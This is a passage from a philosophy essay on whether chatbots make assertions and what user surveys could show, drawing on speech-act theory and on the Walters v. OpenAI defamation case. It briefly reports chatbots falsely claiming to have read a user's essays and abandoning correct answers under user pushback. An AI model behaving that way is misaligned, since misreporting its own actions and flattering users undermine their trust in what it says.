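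Wyatt's own proposal is that a speech act succeeds when it changes what is in order and what is out of order. It would be in order for Bill to turn up at the wedding, so Sally has invited him. When a judge passes sentence and the building collapses before anyone hears it, another judge would have to sentence the prisoner again, so the first sentence did not take effect. Uptake matters in the courtroom because the procedure there requires it. The proposal handles these examples well, but it gives up the claim that uptake is always necessary and moves the theory towards a practice account, which explains speech acts mainly by norms.

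Fisher and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Jacobson's and Bird's intuitions. They gave participants stories in which a listener mistakes the force of what someone says. In one, a detective with photographic proof of a killer's identity tells a colleague, "trust me, it's Mr Jones", and he assumes she is passing on a hunch. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the speaker had performed the act in question. In the first experiment, 401 people read eight stories each, and in the second, 2,003 people read one each.

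Most participants agreed that the speaker had refused, warned or told, despite the misunderstanding. Agreement was highest for refusing, second lowest for telling and lowest for promising. Fisher and colleagues had expected it to be highest for telling. They suggest that some participants may see telling as more like promising, in that the speaker takes on a responsibility to the listener. They also caution that a general tendency to agree with statements could have inflated the ratings.

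The experiments are evidence against the view that uptake is always necessary, at least as ordinary people use these words. They are weak evidence about chatbots. Each story has a speaker with a clear intention and a listener who misses it, whereas a chatbot's user may take a sentence as a claim when there was no intention behind it. To learn whether people think uptake can make up for a missing intention, researchers would need different stories.

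### Two readers of one answer

Ana asks a chatbot about a museum's opening hours, and she and Ben both read the answer on her phone: "The museum closes at six." Ana takes this as a claim. She plans to arrive at four and would feel entitled to complain if the museum were shut. Ben takes it as text that resembles an answer, and rings the museum to find out.

McDonald assumes in her paper that all hearers interpret an utterance alike, and says that cases where they don't challenge every theory of uptake. An uptake theorist could say that the chatbot asserted the sentence to Ana but not to Ben. That works for telling, since a clerk can tell Ana the closing time without telling Ben, who is wearing headphones. It is odder for asserting, because the question of whether the chatbot made an assertion would have no answer until we named a hearer.

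We could avoid this by letting a single hearer's uptake count for everyone, but then the tourist who believes the actor's line would turn it into an assertion. If we instead required everyone's uptake, a visitor who mistook the clerk for a recording could stop her from asserting anything.

A better answer is that only the addressee counts, and Ana typed the question. But suppose Ben asks the same question on his own phone and gets the same sentence. On this view, one output is an assertion and the other isn't, although the chatbot did the same thing both times. Uptake theorists can accept this, since two identical shouts of warning also differ in what they achieve if only one reaches its hearer. Still, the addressee is not always the right judge. Harrison and Tanter (2024), in *Whose Uptake Matters?*, raise the question about sexual refusal, where it would be troubling if the man's interpretation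 settled what the woman had done.

### What a survey of uptake would measure

Ana's actual uptake is how she took the sentence when she read it. Typical uptake is how most users would take it. Reasonable uptake is how an attentive reader with Ana's information would be justified in taking it.

A record of the conversation is the best evidence of actual uptake, although it may show nothing if Ana reads the answer and closes the app. Erdal's 24 conversations are evidence of this kind. A survey can estimate typical uptake if it shows a representative sample of users a real answer and asks how they take it. The airport study in Graz came fairly close, since participants imagined asking the question themselves. Kneer's participants instead judged the hotel robot from outside and knew what it "thought", which the guest did not.

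Typical uptake also depends on whom we count. Suppose that 80% of tourists take a chatbot's answers as claims, but only 20% of software engineers do. If nine users in ten are tourists, then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

so 74% of users take the answers as claims. If nine in ten are engineers, the figure is 26%. A theory that left the matter to the majority would have the chatbot stop asserting when its customers changed, even if nobody changed their mind and the chatbot wrote exactly the same sentences.

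Surveys can't measure reasonable uptake directly, because whether a reader is justified doesn't depend on how many people agree with her. A survey may still be good evidence of reasonable uptake if participants know what the reader knew and pay attention. Whether most users could be wrong is a separate question.

### The radio host and the reasonable reader

An American court applied a test of this kind in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In ChatGPT's summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The actual complaint did not, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia let the suit proceed in a one-page order with little explanation, as Law360 reported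 in *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. In May 2025, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case in her court without a trial.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required Walters to show that the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him or events in which he took part. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. She also found that Walters could not meet the demanding standard of fault that applied to him as a public figure.

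The words "in Riehl's position" limit the ruling. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already knew about the lawsuit. He also knew that chatbots make things up and that the version he was using had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. A prospective employer who looked Walters up would have known nothing about the lawsuit and might reasonably have taken the same sentence as fact. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that reasonable people never take chatbot output as factual. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts, which may hear cases involving very different readers.

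Cason also relied on OpenAI's disclaimers. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as writing that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". Walters had argued that such warnings should not carry much weight. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) describes a brief in which he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who begins each story by admitting that it may not be true.

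Whatever its legal merits, the comparison helps show how a disclaimer affects assertoric force. The gossip's opening applies to a particular story and may reduce it from a claim to a rumour, whereas OpenAI's warning applies to everything ChatGPT produces and does not pick out the doubtful parts. If the museum put up a sign reading "Our staff sometimes make mistakes", visitors would have a reason to check the clerk's answers, but the answers would not become guesses. Likewise, OpenAI's warning gave Riehl good reason to distrust the summary, but much weaker reason to think it wasn't a claim, since claims can be inaccurate.

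Riehl did distrust it, and within about an hour and a half he knew that it was false. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports Cason's finding that Walters had failed to show that Riehl believed the summary. The finding matters in a defamation case because a story that its only reader rejects does little harm to anyone's reputation. It matters much less for uptake, because Riehl, like Bird's burglar, may have understood what kind of utterance he was reading without believing it.

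### Why the law can't settle what assertion is

False-advertising law in the United States gives surveys a larger role. When an advertisement is literally true but allegedly misleading, courts commonly expect evidence of how consumers understood it, and surveys are a standard way to provide it. Researchers often show one group the advertisement and another group a version without the disputed element, then compare what the groups took it to mean. A court can find the advertisement misleading even if it misled only a minority of consumers.

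The same design would work for chatbots. Researchers could show half the participants an answer with a disclaimer and half the same answer without one, and ask each group how they took it. That would measure how the disclaimer changes the way people typically take the answer, whereas Cason ruled as a matter of law on how a reasonable reader in one man's position would take it. But advertising surveys measure what message people received, and people can receive a message from a picture or a package without thinking that it asserted anything.

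Legal tests serve their own purposes, such as protecting reputations and buyers while leaving people free to speak. In the 1890s Alfred Monson sued Madame Tussauds for displaying his waxwork near its Chamber of Horrors, after a Scottish jury had found a murder charge against him "not proven". English judges accepted that a waxwork can be defamatory, but nobody concluded that waxworks make assertions. By contrast, a notorious liar who says something that no reasonable person would believe has still asserted it. In *Walters*, the court could rule on OpenAI's liability without deciding whether the company, the chatbot or nobody had made a statement.

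McDonald gives a similar warning about the trial of Derek Bentley. In 1952, Bentley was on a London rooftop with an armed friend when a policeman told the friend to hand over his gun. Bentley shouted, "Let him have it, Chris!" The court decided that he had urged his friend to shoot, and he was hanged. McDonald points out that some people in a courtroom have more power to interpret than others, and that a trial involves several notions of responsibility, so its verdict cannot guide a theory of ordinary conversation.

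### How much users could decide

If whether an utterance is an assertion depends partly on hearers taking it as one, then data on how users interpret a chatbot's output can capture part of what determines whether the chatbot asserts. What the data could settle would still depend on the role that this uptake by hearers plays.

On the view of Austin, Hornsby and Langton, researchers could in principle show that chatbots do not assert by finding that users never take them to be asserting. Finding that users do take them to be asserting would not show that they assert, because a required intention, procedure or power may still be missing. The exchanges that Guinzburg published and Erdal collected suggest that some users respond to chatbots as if they were making claims. If so, the condition on hearers is sometimes met, and the remaining disagreement is about the other conditions.

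If hearers' uptake only determines which of several possible speech acts a speaker performed, as it does with Celia's orders, users might settle whether a chatbot's sentence is a claim or a guess, but someone would first have to show that the sentence was a speech act at all.

Finding that users take chatbot output as assertion would be enough only if uptake is sufficient for assertion. Anyone who thinks it is sufficient has to explain why the tourist who believed the actor's line did not turn it into an assertion. The obvious explanation is that the tourist should have realised he was watching a play. But that adds a condition about what hearers ought to recognise, and surveys of how they actually respond cannot show whether it is met.

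## If convention makes an assertion, can a survey find it?

The tourist who believed the actor's line misunderstood a practice. Actors don't vouch for what they say on stage, and audiences who know this don't hold them to it. On a practice account, conventions and norms like this one distinguish the clerk's assertion from the actor's line. Researchers can observe much of a practice, because it consists largely of what people do and what they expect of one another. But asserting involves both a speaker and an audience, and users are only the audience for what a chatbot says.

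### Lanterns in a belfry

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known account of convention in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do so. For example, drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side will do.

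In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone use Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere to explain how this applies to communication. The sexton of a Boston church can find out whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and Revere has to decide where to mount the defence. The sexton signals by hanging one lantern or two. Each man gets a payoff of 1 if the defence is in the right place and 0 if it isn't.

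| | Revere takes one as land, two as sea | Revere takes one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning neither man could do better by changing only his own policy. Which pair they use depends on their expectations of each other, because nothing about lanterns favours either pair. For Lewis, the signal's meaning consists in those expectations.

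This simple model does not distinguish assertions from orders. Lepore and Stone point out that one lantern could equally mean "The British are coming by land" or "Prepare the land defences". The payoffs are the same either way, so researchers could know exactly how people respond to a signal and still not know whether it was a report or an order.

Lewis later refined his definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a regularity in what people do or believe is a convention in a population if six conditions nearly always hold:

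1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. This belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform as well.
4. People generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but one.
5. At least one other regularity could have met the previous two conditions.
6. Everyone knows all this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

### Truthfulness and trust

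According to Lewis, the convention behind a language is one of truthfulness and trust. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his definition of being truthful in a language, which is to try never to utter untrue sentences of it. To be trusting is to expect others to be truthful, and so to tend to believe what they say. The clerk is truthful if she says that the museum closes at six only when she believes it does. The visitor is trusting if he believes it because she said so. Each gives the other a reason to take part. She wants him to know the closing time and expects him to believe her, and he expects her to get it right if she can.

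Now let the population consist of a chatbot and its users. The table sets out what each condition would require on the two sides.

| Condition | What a study of users could measure | What would have to hold of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conformity | Whether users believe its answers | It tries not to write falsehoods |
| 2. Belief about others | Whether users expect it to be truthful | It expects users to believe it |
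| 3. Reason to conform | Whether users believe it less once they expect it to be careless | Users' trust gives it a reason to be truthful |
| 4. Preference | Whether users want it to be truthful without exception | It prefers general truthfulness and trust |
| 5. Alternative | Little, since other languages already supply alternatives | It could have followed one of them |
| 6. Common knowledge | What users think other users expect | It knows what users expect, and that they know it |

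Surveys and experiments could, with some care, fill in most of the middle column. The third condition requires a good reason, and a questionnaire can only show that users treat something as a reason. Tyler Burge objected to the sixth condition in 1975, arguing that people who believe theirs is the only possible language still have linguistic conventions. If he is right, finding users who have never thought about alternatives is not evidence against a convention.

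No survey of users can establish what is in the right-hand column. Researchers can check a chatbot's answers against the facts, but that only measures accuracy, and Lewis's condition requires trying to tell the truth. A recorded message can always give the correct closing time without trying to do anything.

Users' trust may not even be trust of the kind Lewis had in mind. Say that a wasted trip to the museum would cost Ana £20 in fares and annoyance, and that ringing up to check would cost her £1 in trouble. If e is the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong, she does better to rely on it without ringing whenever

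20e < 1

that is, whenever the chance of error is below 5%. The sum comes out the same if she is reading a sign or talking to a clerk. A survey that found widespread reliance on chatbots would therefore fit a convention of truthfulness and trust, but would fit the sensible use of an instrument just as well.

In *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz describes once thinking that Lewis's trust condition is mostly redundant, because anyone who takes part in a convention of truthfulness already expects others to be truthful. If so, the convention consists mainly of truthfulness, the half that users can't report on.

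Honeybees tell one another where nectar is by a "waggle dance", which works because the watchers' responses match the dancers' signals, as Revere's matched the sexton's. Lepore and Stone think Lewis's definition doesn't seem to fit the bees, because a convention depends on learned expectations about others and the bees may be hardwired. A chatbot isn't hardwired in quite that way, since it learned its regularities from human writing and would have learned different ones from different writing. But learning to continue a text isn't obviously learning what to expect of an audience. If we dropped the requirement of learned expectations and counted any learned or evolved match between signals and responses, chatbots might qualify. But so would bees, and few people would say that a bee asserts anything about the nectar.

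### Words that keep their meaning

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots need not take part in linguistic conventions, but argue that the chatbots' sentences still have ordinary meanings. (Matthew Stone is a co-author of both papers.) They start with what makes something a particular word. "Racket" is two words in English, one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. On their view, which word a speaker has used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced the sound, and each entry goes back through earlier speakers to the word's origin. They argue that a language model picks up its words from human writing through a comparable chain, whereas a wave that happened to trace "Spain" in the sand would have no such history.

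A word produced in this way has its conventional meaning. In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to the doctor's own child but sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. Stone and Stojnić find it bizarre to say that the nurse was under an illusion of meaning, because the sentence did mean what the nurse took it to mean. People could still reasonably disagree about whether the doctor gave an instruction by accident or gave none.

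Stone and Stojnić distinguish meaning from assertion for chatbots as well, and do not conclude that chatbots assert. Their argument that chatbot output has meaning removes one obstacle to that conclusion, since nobody can assert that the museum closes at six with a meaningless string of marks.

They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output we can interpret as chess moves although the program isn't intentionally following the rules. They don't go on to say that a chatbot makes assertions much as the program moves a bishop, and this may not follow even if asserting is a move in a conventional game. Moving a bishop involves little more than getting it to a permitted square in one's turn. Several philosophers think that an assertion also makes the asserter answerable for something, and it is harder to see how a program could be answerable.

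### Keeping score

Robert Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which people keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to. When the clerk says that the museum closes at six, the visitor counts her as committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that the museum will be shut at seven. If he learns that she was guessing, he can deny that she was entitled to the claim, but she is still committed to it.

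*Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (Schlangen, 2025) quotes Brandom, who calls such commitments "creatures of the practical attitudes" of a linguistic community. People have them because others treat them as having them. On this view, the construal data would record part of what creates the commitments, just as shopkeepers' acceptance of a banknote helps make it money. By treating ChatGPT as answerable for its asteroid number, the user who corrected the number would have helped make ChatGPT answerable for it.

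However, Brandom bases commitments on the practices that govern these attitudes, and people can get a practice wrong. A visitor who holds the parrot to its closing time is keeping score badly. Even if a survey found a thousand such visitors, they would all be mistaken unless the practice itself had changed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that hearers can attribute commitments to a language model, but that scorekeeping requires participants to assess each other and hold each other to account. The chatbot would therefore have to keep score too. Researchers could test how well it keeps track of what a user has said, but no survey of users would show whether it holds anybody to account.

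John MacFarlane says that asserting something involves three commitments. Someone who asserts that the museum closes at six must withdraw the claim if it is shown to be false, justify it if someone appropriately challenges it, and accept responsibility if someone acts on it and it proves false.

Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots behave much like people with commitments of this sort. The chatbots defend and explain what they have written, mostly avoid contradicting it, and take it back when it turns out to be unsupported. But they may also take back too much. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. If a clerk changed her answer about the closing time whenever a visitor frowned, we would doubt that she was committed to any particular time. In any case, being committed to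 withdrawing a false claim is different from being disposed to withdraw it. A clerk who refuses to admit a mistake is still committed to withdrawing her false claim, which is why the visitor can blame her.

MacFarlane's third commitment is the hardest for a chatbot. If the visitor finds the doors locked, the clerk may be embarrassed or get into trouble with her manager. Schlangen argues that a commitment must be able to have consequences when broken. He considers the reply that a chatbot does suffer consequences, since users may abandon it and its developer may retrain it, but he thinks this gives only "some semblance of accountability", and only in aggregate. Nothing happens to whatever answered Ana, though her complaint might become one of millions of signals that help shape a later model.

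It isn't even clear what answered Ana. Suppose the chatbot tells her "six" on Monday and "five" in a new conversation on Tuesday. A clerk who did this would have to withdraw one of the statements. Whether the chatbot has contradicted itself depends on whether the supposed asserter is a single conversation, the underlying model or the product as a whole. A survey could find out whether users mean the conversation, the model or the product when they write "you", but they may never have thought about it.

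### When is a bad reputation bad for you?

According to Butlin and Viebahn, something can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and those it interacts with can subject it to sanctions.

A thing's function is roughly what it is there to do. A language model that has only learned to predict text is there to produce likely continuations, so any plausible time will do after "The museum closes at". Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model fails the first requirement, but they allow that developers can give a model's outputs a descriptive function by training it further to produce answers that are correct or well grounded in a source. Williams and Bayne point out that people use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the answers are informative often enough, which helps to explain why chatbots continue to exist. Records of what people use chatbots for are therefore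 some evidence of the function of chatbots' outputs.

Sanctioning, as Williams and Bayne report the account, has three parts:

- those who interact with the asserter keep track of its credibility;
- the asserter is sensitive to their doing so;
- losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Data on how users construe chatbots can establish the first part. Researchers could ask people which chatbot they would trust about opening hours, or check whether users start asking for sources after they catch a mistake. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's credibility.

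They also allow that some chatbots might meet the second part, because developers adjust models in response to people's assessments of their answers. But as Stone and Stojnić describe that training, the scores reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the person now using the system. So a chatbot may be sensitive to what raters thought of earlier answers but not to Ana's growing doubts about this one. An experimenter could test this by having users object to some answers and not others, then comparing how carefully the chatbot responds to the next question.

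Butlin and Viebahn add the third part because the thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints meets the first two, yet a bad reputation does it no harm. They suggest that nothing can be bad for a system unless it is conscious or cares about something, though they say only that this is probably so, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. Users' opinions cannmake a chatbot meet them. Two-thirds of the Americans in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they could be wrong, like the villagers judging a mushroom.

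The third part is open to doubt. A clerk on her last day before emigrating may have nothing to lose if she gets the closing time wrong, but she still asserts it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is the kind of being that others can sanction, even if nobody can do much to her today. Chess is a more awkward case for them, because a program that gets checkmated has lost the game even though losing isn't bad for it. In the same way, a program might make assertions and lose credibility even though that loss isn't bad for it.

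One answer is that sanctions exist to keep people honest, and they work only on those who have something to lose. This explains why a community would have the practice, but it doesn't obviously follow that every participant must have something to lose. A chatbot's developer certainly has something to lose, and it trains the model partly to protect its own reputation. Sanctions could then have much of their usual effect on what the chatbot writes without being bad for the chatbot. The thermometer example shows that the first two parts are not enough, but it doesn't show that interests are what must be added, because a thermometer also lacks other things, such as language and the ability to respond when asked for its grounds.

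Surveys about whether an assertion requires knowledge, or only belief or truth, do not help settle this dispute. They concern what the rule of assertion is, while Butlin and Viebahn ask what it takes for any such rule to apply to a chatbot.

### Pagin's test

Peter Pagin argued in 2004 that assertion isn't a social act. He proposed testing any theory that identifies asserting with some social effect by finding a sentence that explicitly brings about the effect and asking whether someone who utters it has made the assertion. If asserting that the museum closes at six were just committing oneself to its truth, the clerk could assert it by saying "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the museum closes at six." Pagin thinks she would have made the commitment without making the assertion. Similarly, someone who bets £10 that the museum closes at six will lose money if wrong,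 but may have taken the bet only because the odds were good.

Marsili and Mitchell Green replied in 2021 that the test produces too many counterexamples. The test does rely heavily on how a very odd sentence strikes us. Many people would probably hear the clerk's declaration as a pompous way of asserting the closing time. If she said "I hereby assert that the museum closes at six", which has the same form, it would be strange to deny that she had asserted it. The bet seems more persuasive, but it only shows that a penalty for being wrong isn't sufficient for assertion. Butlin and Viebahn treat liability to sanction as a requirement and don't say that it is sufficient.

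If Pagin is right, people's habit of holding speakers answerable is a normal consequence of assertion, not part of what assertion is. Data about that habit could then at most be evidence about whether chatbots make assertions. He later proposed that an assertion is, roughly, an utterance that seems to be made partly because it is true. Researchers could test chatbots for this without users, by changing the opening hours on the page that a chatbot consults and seeing whether its answer changes to match. Many chatbots would presumably pass, but so would a talking thermometer, which would report a higher temperature if someone moved it to a warmer room.

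### The girl who went for flour

A chatbot's sentence might commit somebody other than the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for what machines say lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". Williams and Bayne retell his example, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour. She speaks as a proxy for her father, the principal, who is responsible for what she says, so the request is really his. A chatbot could likewise convey its developer's assertions without itself meeting any of the requirements for being an asserter.

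The idea suits older software well. Stone and Stojnić mention form letters from banks and automatic signs at railway stations. Designers decided what information each message would express and how, so we can easily treat the message as the bank's or the railway's. But no designer decided that ChatGPT should tell Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays. Williams and Bayne similarly object to the proxy account because typical chatbot conversations have no clear equivalent of the father.

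The proxy account works better when a person or company authorises the output in advance or adopts it afterwards. If the museum approves a set of answers for its website's chatbot, the museum is asserting them. If Ana reads an answer and texts Ben "It closes at six", she is asserting that. Neither case covers the answer Ana read if it came from a general-purpose chatbot and nobody had reviewed it.

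Companies are sometimes held responsible for unreviewed sentences too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Legal liability doesn't show that Air Canada made an assertion, but an airline's chatbot explaining the airline's own fares is among the strongest cases for the proxy account.

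In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the account fails for more general assistants. He imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it will take about a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology, and Alexa was only a proxy. But suppose Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't, or tells an owner in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight when that is true only in Hong Kong. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon to these statements, because it sold a product that learns from its mistakes, and nobody there chose the words or could have predicted them.

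A speaker is also normally answerable for an assertion to someone in particular. If Ana tells Ben the wrong closing time, she owes an explanation to Ben but not to a stranger. Alexa's owner likewise expects somebody to answer to her for its statements, but neither Alexa nor Amazon seems to be the right candidate. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers to broaden it.

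Part of the gap comes from the manual. A company that sold ordinary clocks could not escape complaints by announcing that they needed a year to learn the time, and Löhr himself says that Amazon would be liable if the errors continued for too long. He also finds the second option unattractive because it would leave us with no language for what chatbots do. This seems exaggerated, since Schlangen uses "assertion′", with a prime mark, for an utterance that can change what hearers believe without giving them the entitlement that comes with a speaker's commitment. The difference matters when somebody challenges the hearer. If Ben asks Ana how she knows that the museum closes at six, she can say that the clerk told her, and the clerk then has to justify it. Schlangen thinks that if she got it from a chatbot, she has to justify it herself.

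A survey could ask users whom they would hold to a chatbot's statement: the chatbot, its developer, the business that runs the website, or nobody. The answers would show whom users treat as the principal. But the father in Nickel's story became the principal by sending his daughter to the shop. He would not have become one merely because the shopkeeper assumed he had sent her.

### Can a company announce what its chatbot is doing?

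Under Lewis's definition, people can set up a convention explicitly. Lepore and Stone give the example of a group that agrees to defer to an authority, on the model of the Académie Française. Developers might seem well placed to be such an authority. OpenAI could announce that nothing ChatGPT writes is an assertion, or Anthropic could announce that some of what Claude writes is.

An announcement creates a convention only if people go along with it. Many French speakers still say "mail" although the Académie prefers "courriel". If users kept relying on ChatGPT's answers, challenging them and repeating them to friends, a notice denying that the answers were assertions would describe the practice poorly.

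Existing disclaimers don't go that far. The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which helped OpenAI in the Walters case, concerns how reliable the answers are, not what kind of speech act they are. Schlangen gives it as an example of what developers should not write. He would rather have people trust a chatbot "as much as you trust a conversation in a dream", or think of it as improvised theatre, with an actor playing someone who is talking to them. A notice like that would at least address assertoric force, because it would liken the chatbot to an actor rather than an unreliable clerk. But it would have to compete with everything else users learn about the product, as when Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 for a camp and found that the camps were real.

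Developers also publish rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay or role-play the user has requested. This distinction is much like the one between the clerk and the actor. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company groups its guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

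These documents are more useful than a survey for the truthfulness half of Lewis's convention, because they show what the developers are aiming for in training, though not that the training has worked. Anthropic also can't make Claude's outputs sincere assertions by classifying them as such, just as the museum couldn't do this for its parrot. And a convention requires common knowledge, whereas most users have probably never read either document. Users may still know the distinction from experience, since people who ask for a ghost story don't complain that it is untrue. Researchers could test this by showing people the same false sentence in a requested story, a requested sales pitch and an answer to a factual question, and asking in which cases the chatbot had done something wrong.

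*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes an "assertibility constraint" for AI, which would require a system's outputs to rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on its confidence alone. A chatbot following this rule would give the museum's closing time only with something like a link to the museum's own page, and would otherwise say it couldn't tell. Users might come to expect the link and object when it was missing, as visitors would object to a clerk who refused to say how she knew. Surveys repeated over several years could track that expectation as it grew, but someone would still have to check the links to find out whether the chatbot was following the rule.

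## If assertion depends on the speaker's mind, what can a survey add?

A chatbot could link every claim to a good source and still assert nothing on a speaker-state account. Ana can't check the chatbot's intentions the way she can check a link. Whether surveys of users can help here depends partly on which states an assertion requires.

### A handkerchief, a photograph and a drawing

The definition adapted from Paul Grice requires the clerk to intend that the visitor believe her, recognise that intention, and believe her partly because he recognises it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, added the second and third conditions because simpler definitions gave the wrong result in some cases.

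Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene may intend the detective to believe that its owner is guilty. But he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention. He still hasn't told her that John is dead, because the head alone is enough to convince her.

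Grice illustrates the third condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Both show a man being too familiar with somebody else's wife. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone meant to inform him. The drawing gives him a reason for suspicion only if he thinks the artist meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

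If Ana believes a chatbot's answer because its answers have usually been right, she is treating it like the photograph. If she believes it because she thinks the chatbot is trying to inform her, she is treating it like the drawing. Researchers could find out which is more common by asking users whether they would still believe an answer after learning that nothing had been trying to inform them. But that would reveal users' reasons for believing the chatbot, whereas Grice's third condition concerns the reasons the speaker intends them to have.

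The three conditions may be too strict even for people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a speaker can stonewall, repeating an assertion with no hope of convincing anybody. The conditions may also be too lax. Strawson noticed that a speaker could have all three intentions while wanting the hearer to think that she didn't. He added a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the third, but a speaker could have all four while trying to hide the fourth.

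### Saying what one does not believe

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle identifies a speech act mainly by its point, which he calls its essential condition. The point of an assertion is to represent how things are, and the speaker needn't be trying to convince anyone. Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective writes down everything he takes, and both end up with the same words on paper. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the mistake by changing the word. The shopper can't correct his mistake that way, because his purchases were supposed to match the list.

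A chatbot's answer about a museum's opening hours is like the detective's list in that the answer is at fault if it doesn't match the actual hours. A thermometer reading is also at fault if it doesn't match the temperature. But Searle also requires the speaker to intend the utterance to count as an undertaking that things are as she says, and a thermometer has no such intention.

Searle's other main condition is the sincerity condition, which for assertion requires that the speaker believe what she says. Calling it a condition is a little misleading, because a speaker who violates it still asserts. A clerk who wants to go home early may tell a visitor that the museum closes at five, although she believes it closes at six. According to Searle, she expresses a belief she doesn't have. This explains why it would be odd for her to say "I state that the museum closes at five, but I don't believe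 it."

People can also assert something they don't believe without wanting to deceive anyone. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, a teacher named Stella believes in creationism but knows that the scientific evidence favours evolution. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she thinks that is what a teacher should say. If Stella and the lying clerk both make assertions, asserting something doesn't require believing it. Showing that a chatbot didn't believe a sentence would therefore not rule out that it had asserted it.

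In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams of Williams and Bayne, who quote him) connected assertion with "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On this view, an honest clerk and a lying one share the capacity to make that decision. The liar has a belief about the closing time and chooses to say something else, and the honest clerk could have done the same. Williams thought that a machine without this capacity made assertions only in "heavy scare-quotes", even if everything it produced was true.

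On this view, an asserter must be able to have beliefs and decide whether to express them. One correct answer about a museum is little evidence of either ability.

### Can a survey reveal a speaker's state of mind?

A critic of surveys might argue as follows:

1. A chatbot asserts only if it has certain beliefs and intentions, or at least the capacity for them.
2. Whether it has them does not depend on what users think.
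3. A survey of users records only what users think.
4. Therefore, no survey of users can reveal whether a chatbot asserts.

Surveys may help to test the first premise, which is about what assertion requires. Researchers could describe one clerk who mutters "The museum closes at six" in her sleep and another who says it at her desk, and ask people whether each has claimed anything. A third clerk, who is awake but says it only to test a microphone, would help to separate the effect of intention from that of being conscious. If people said that only the clerk at her desk had claimed anything, that would suggest that the ordinary concept of assertion requires an intention to inform. It would not show whether a chatbot has such an intention. Kneer's participants did not have to decide that, because the story told them what the robot thought.

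A survey might instead count against the first premise. Suppose researchers asked people both whether a chatbot had claimed that the museum closes at six and whether it had meant to inform anyone. If many answered yes to the first and no to the second, either their concept of claiming doesn't require an intention or they were using "claimed" loosely.

The third premise is nearly true. Users can also report what they have seen a chatbot do, such as change its answer when they objected, but a record of the conversation would usually be more reliable than their memory.

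Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Villagers' opinions can show that a mushroom is edible, even though they don't make it edible. Likewise, visitors' opinions don't determine what the clerk meant, but a thousand visitors who heard her would be excellent witnesses to it.

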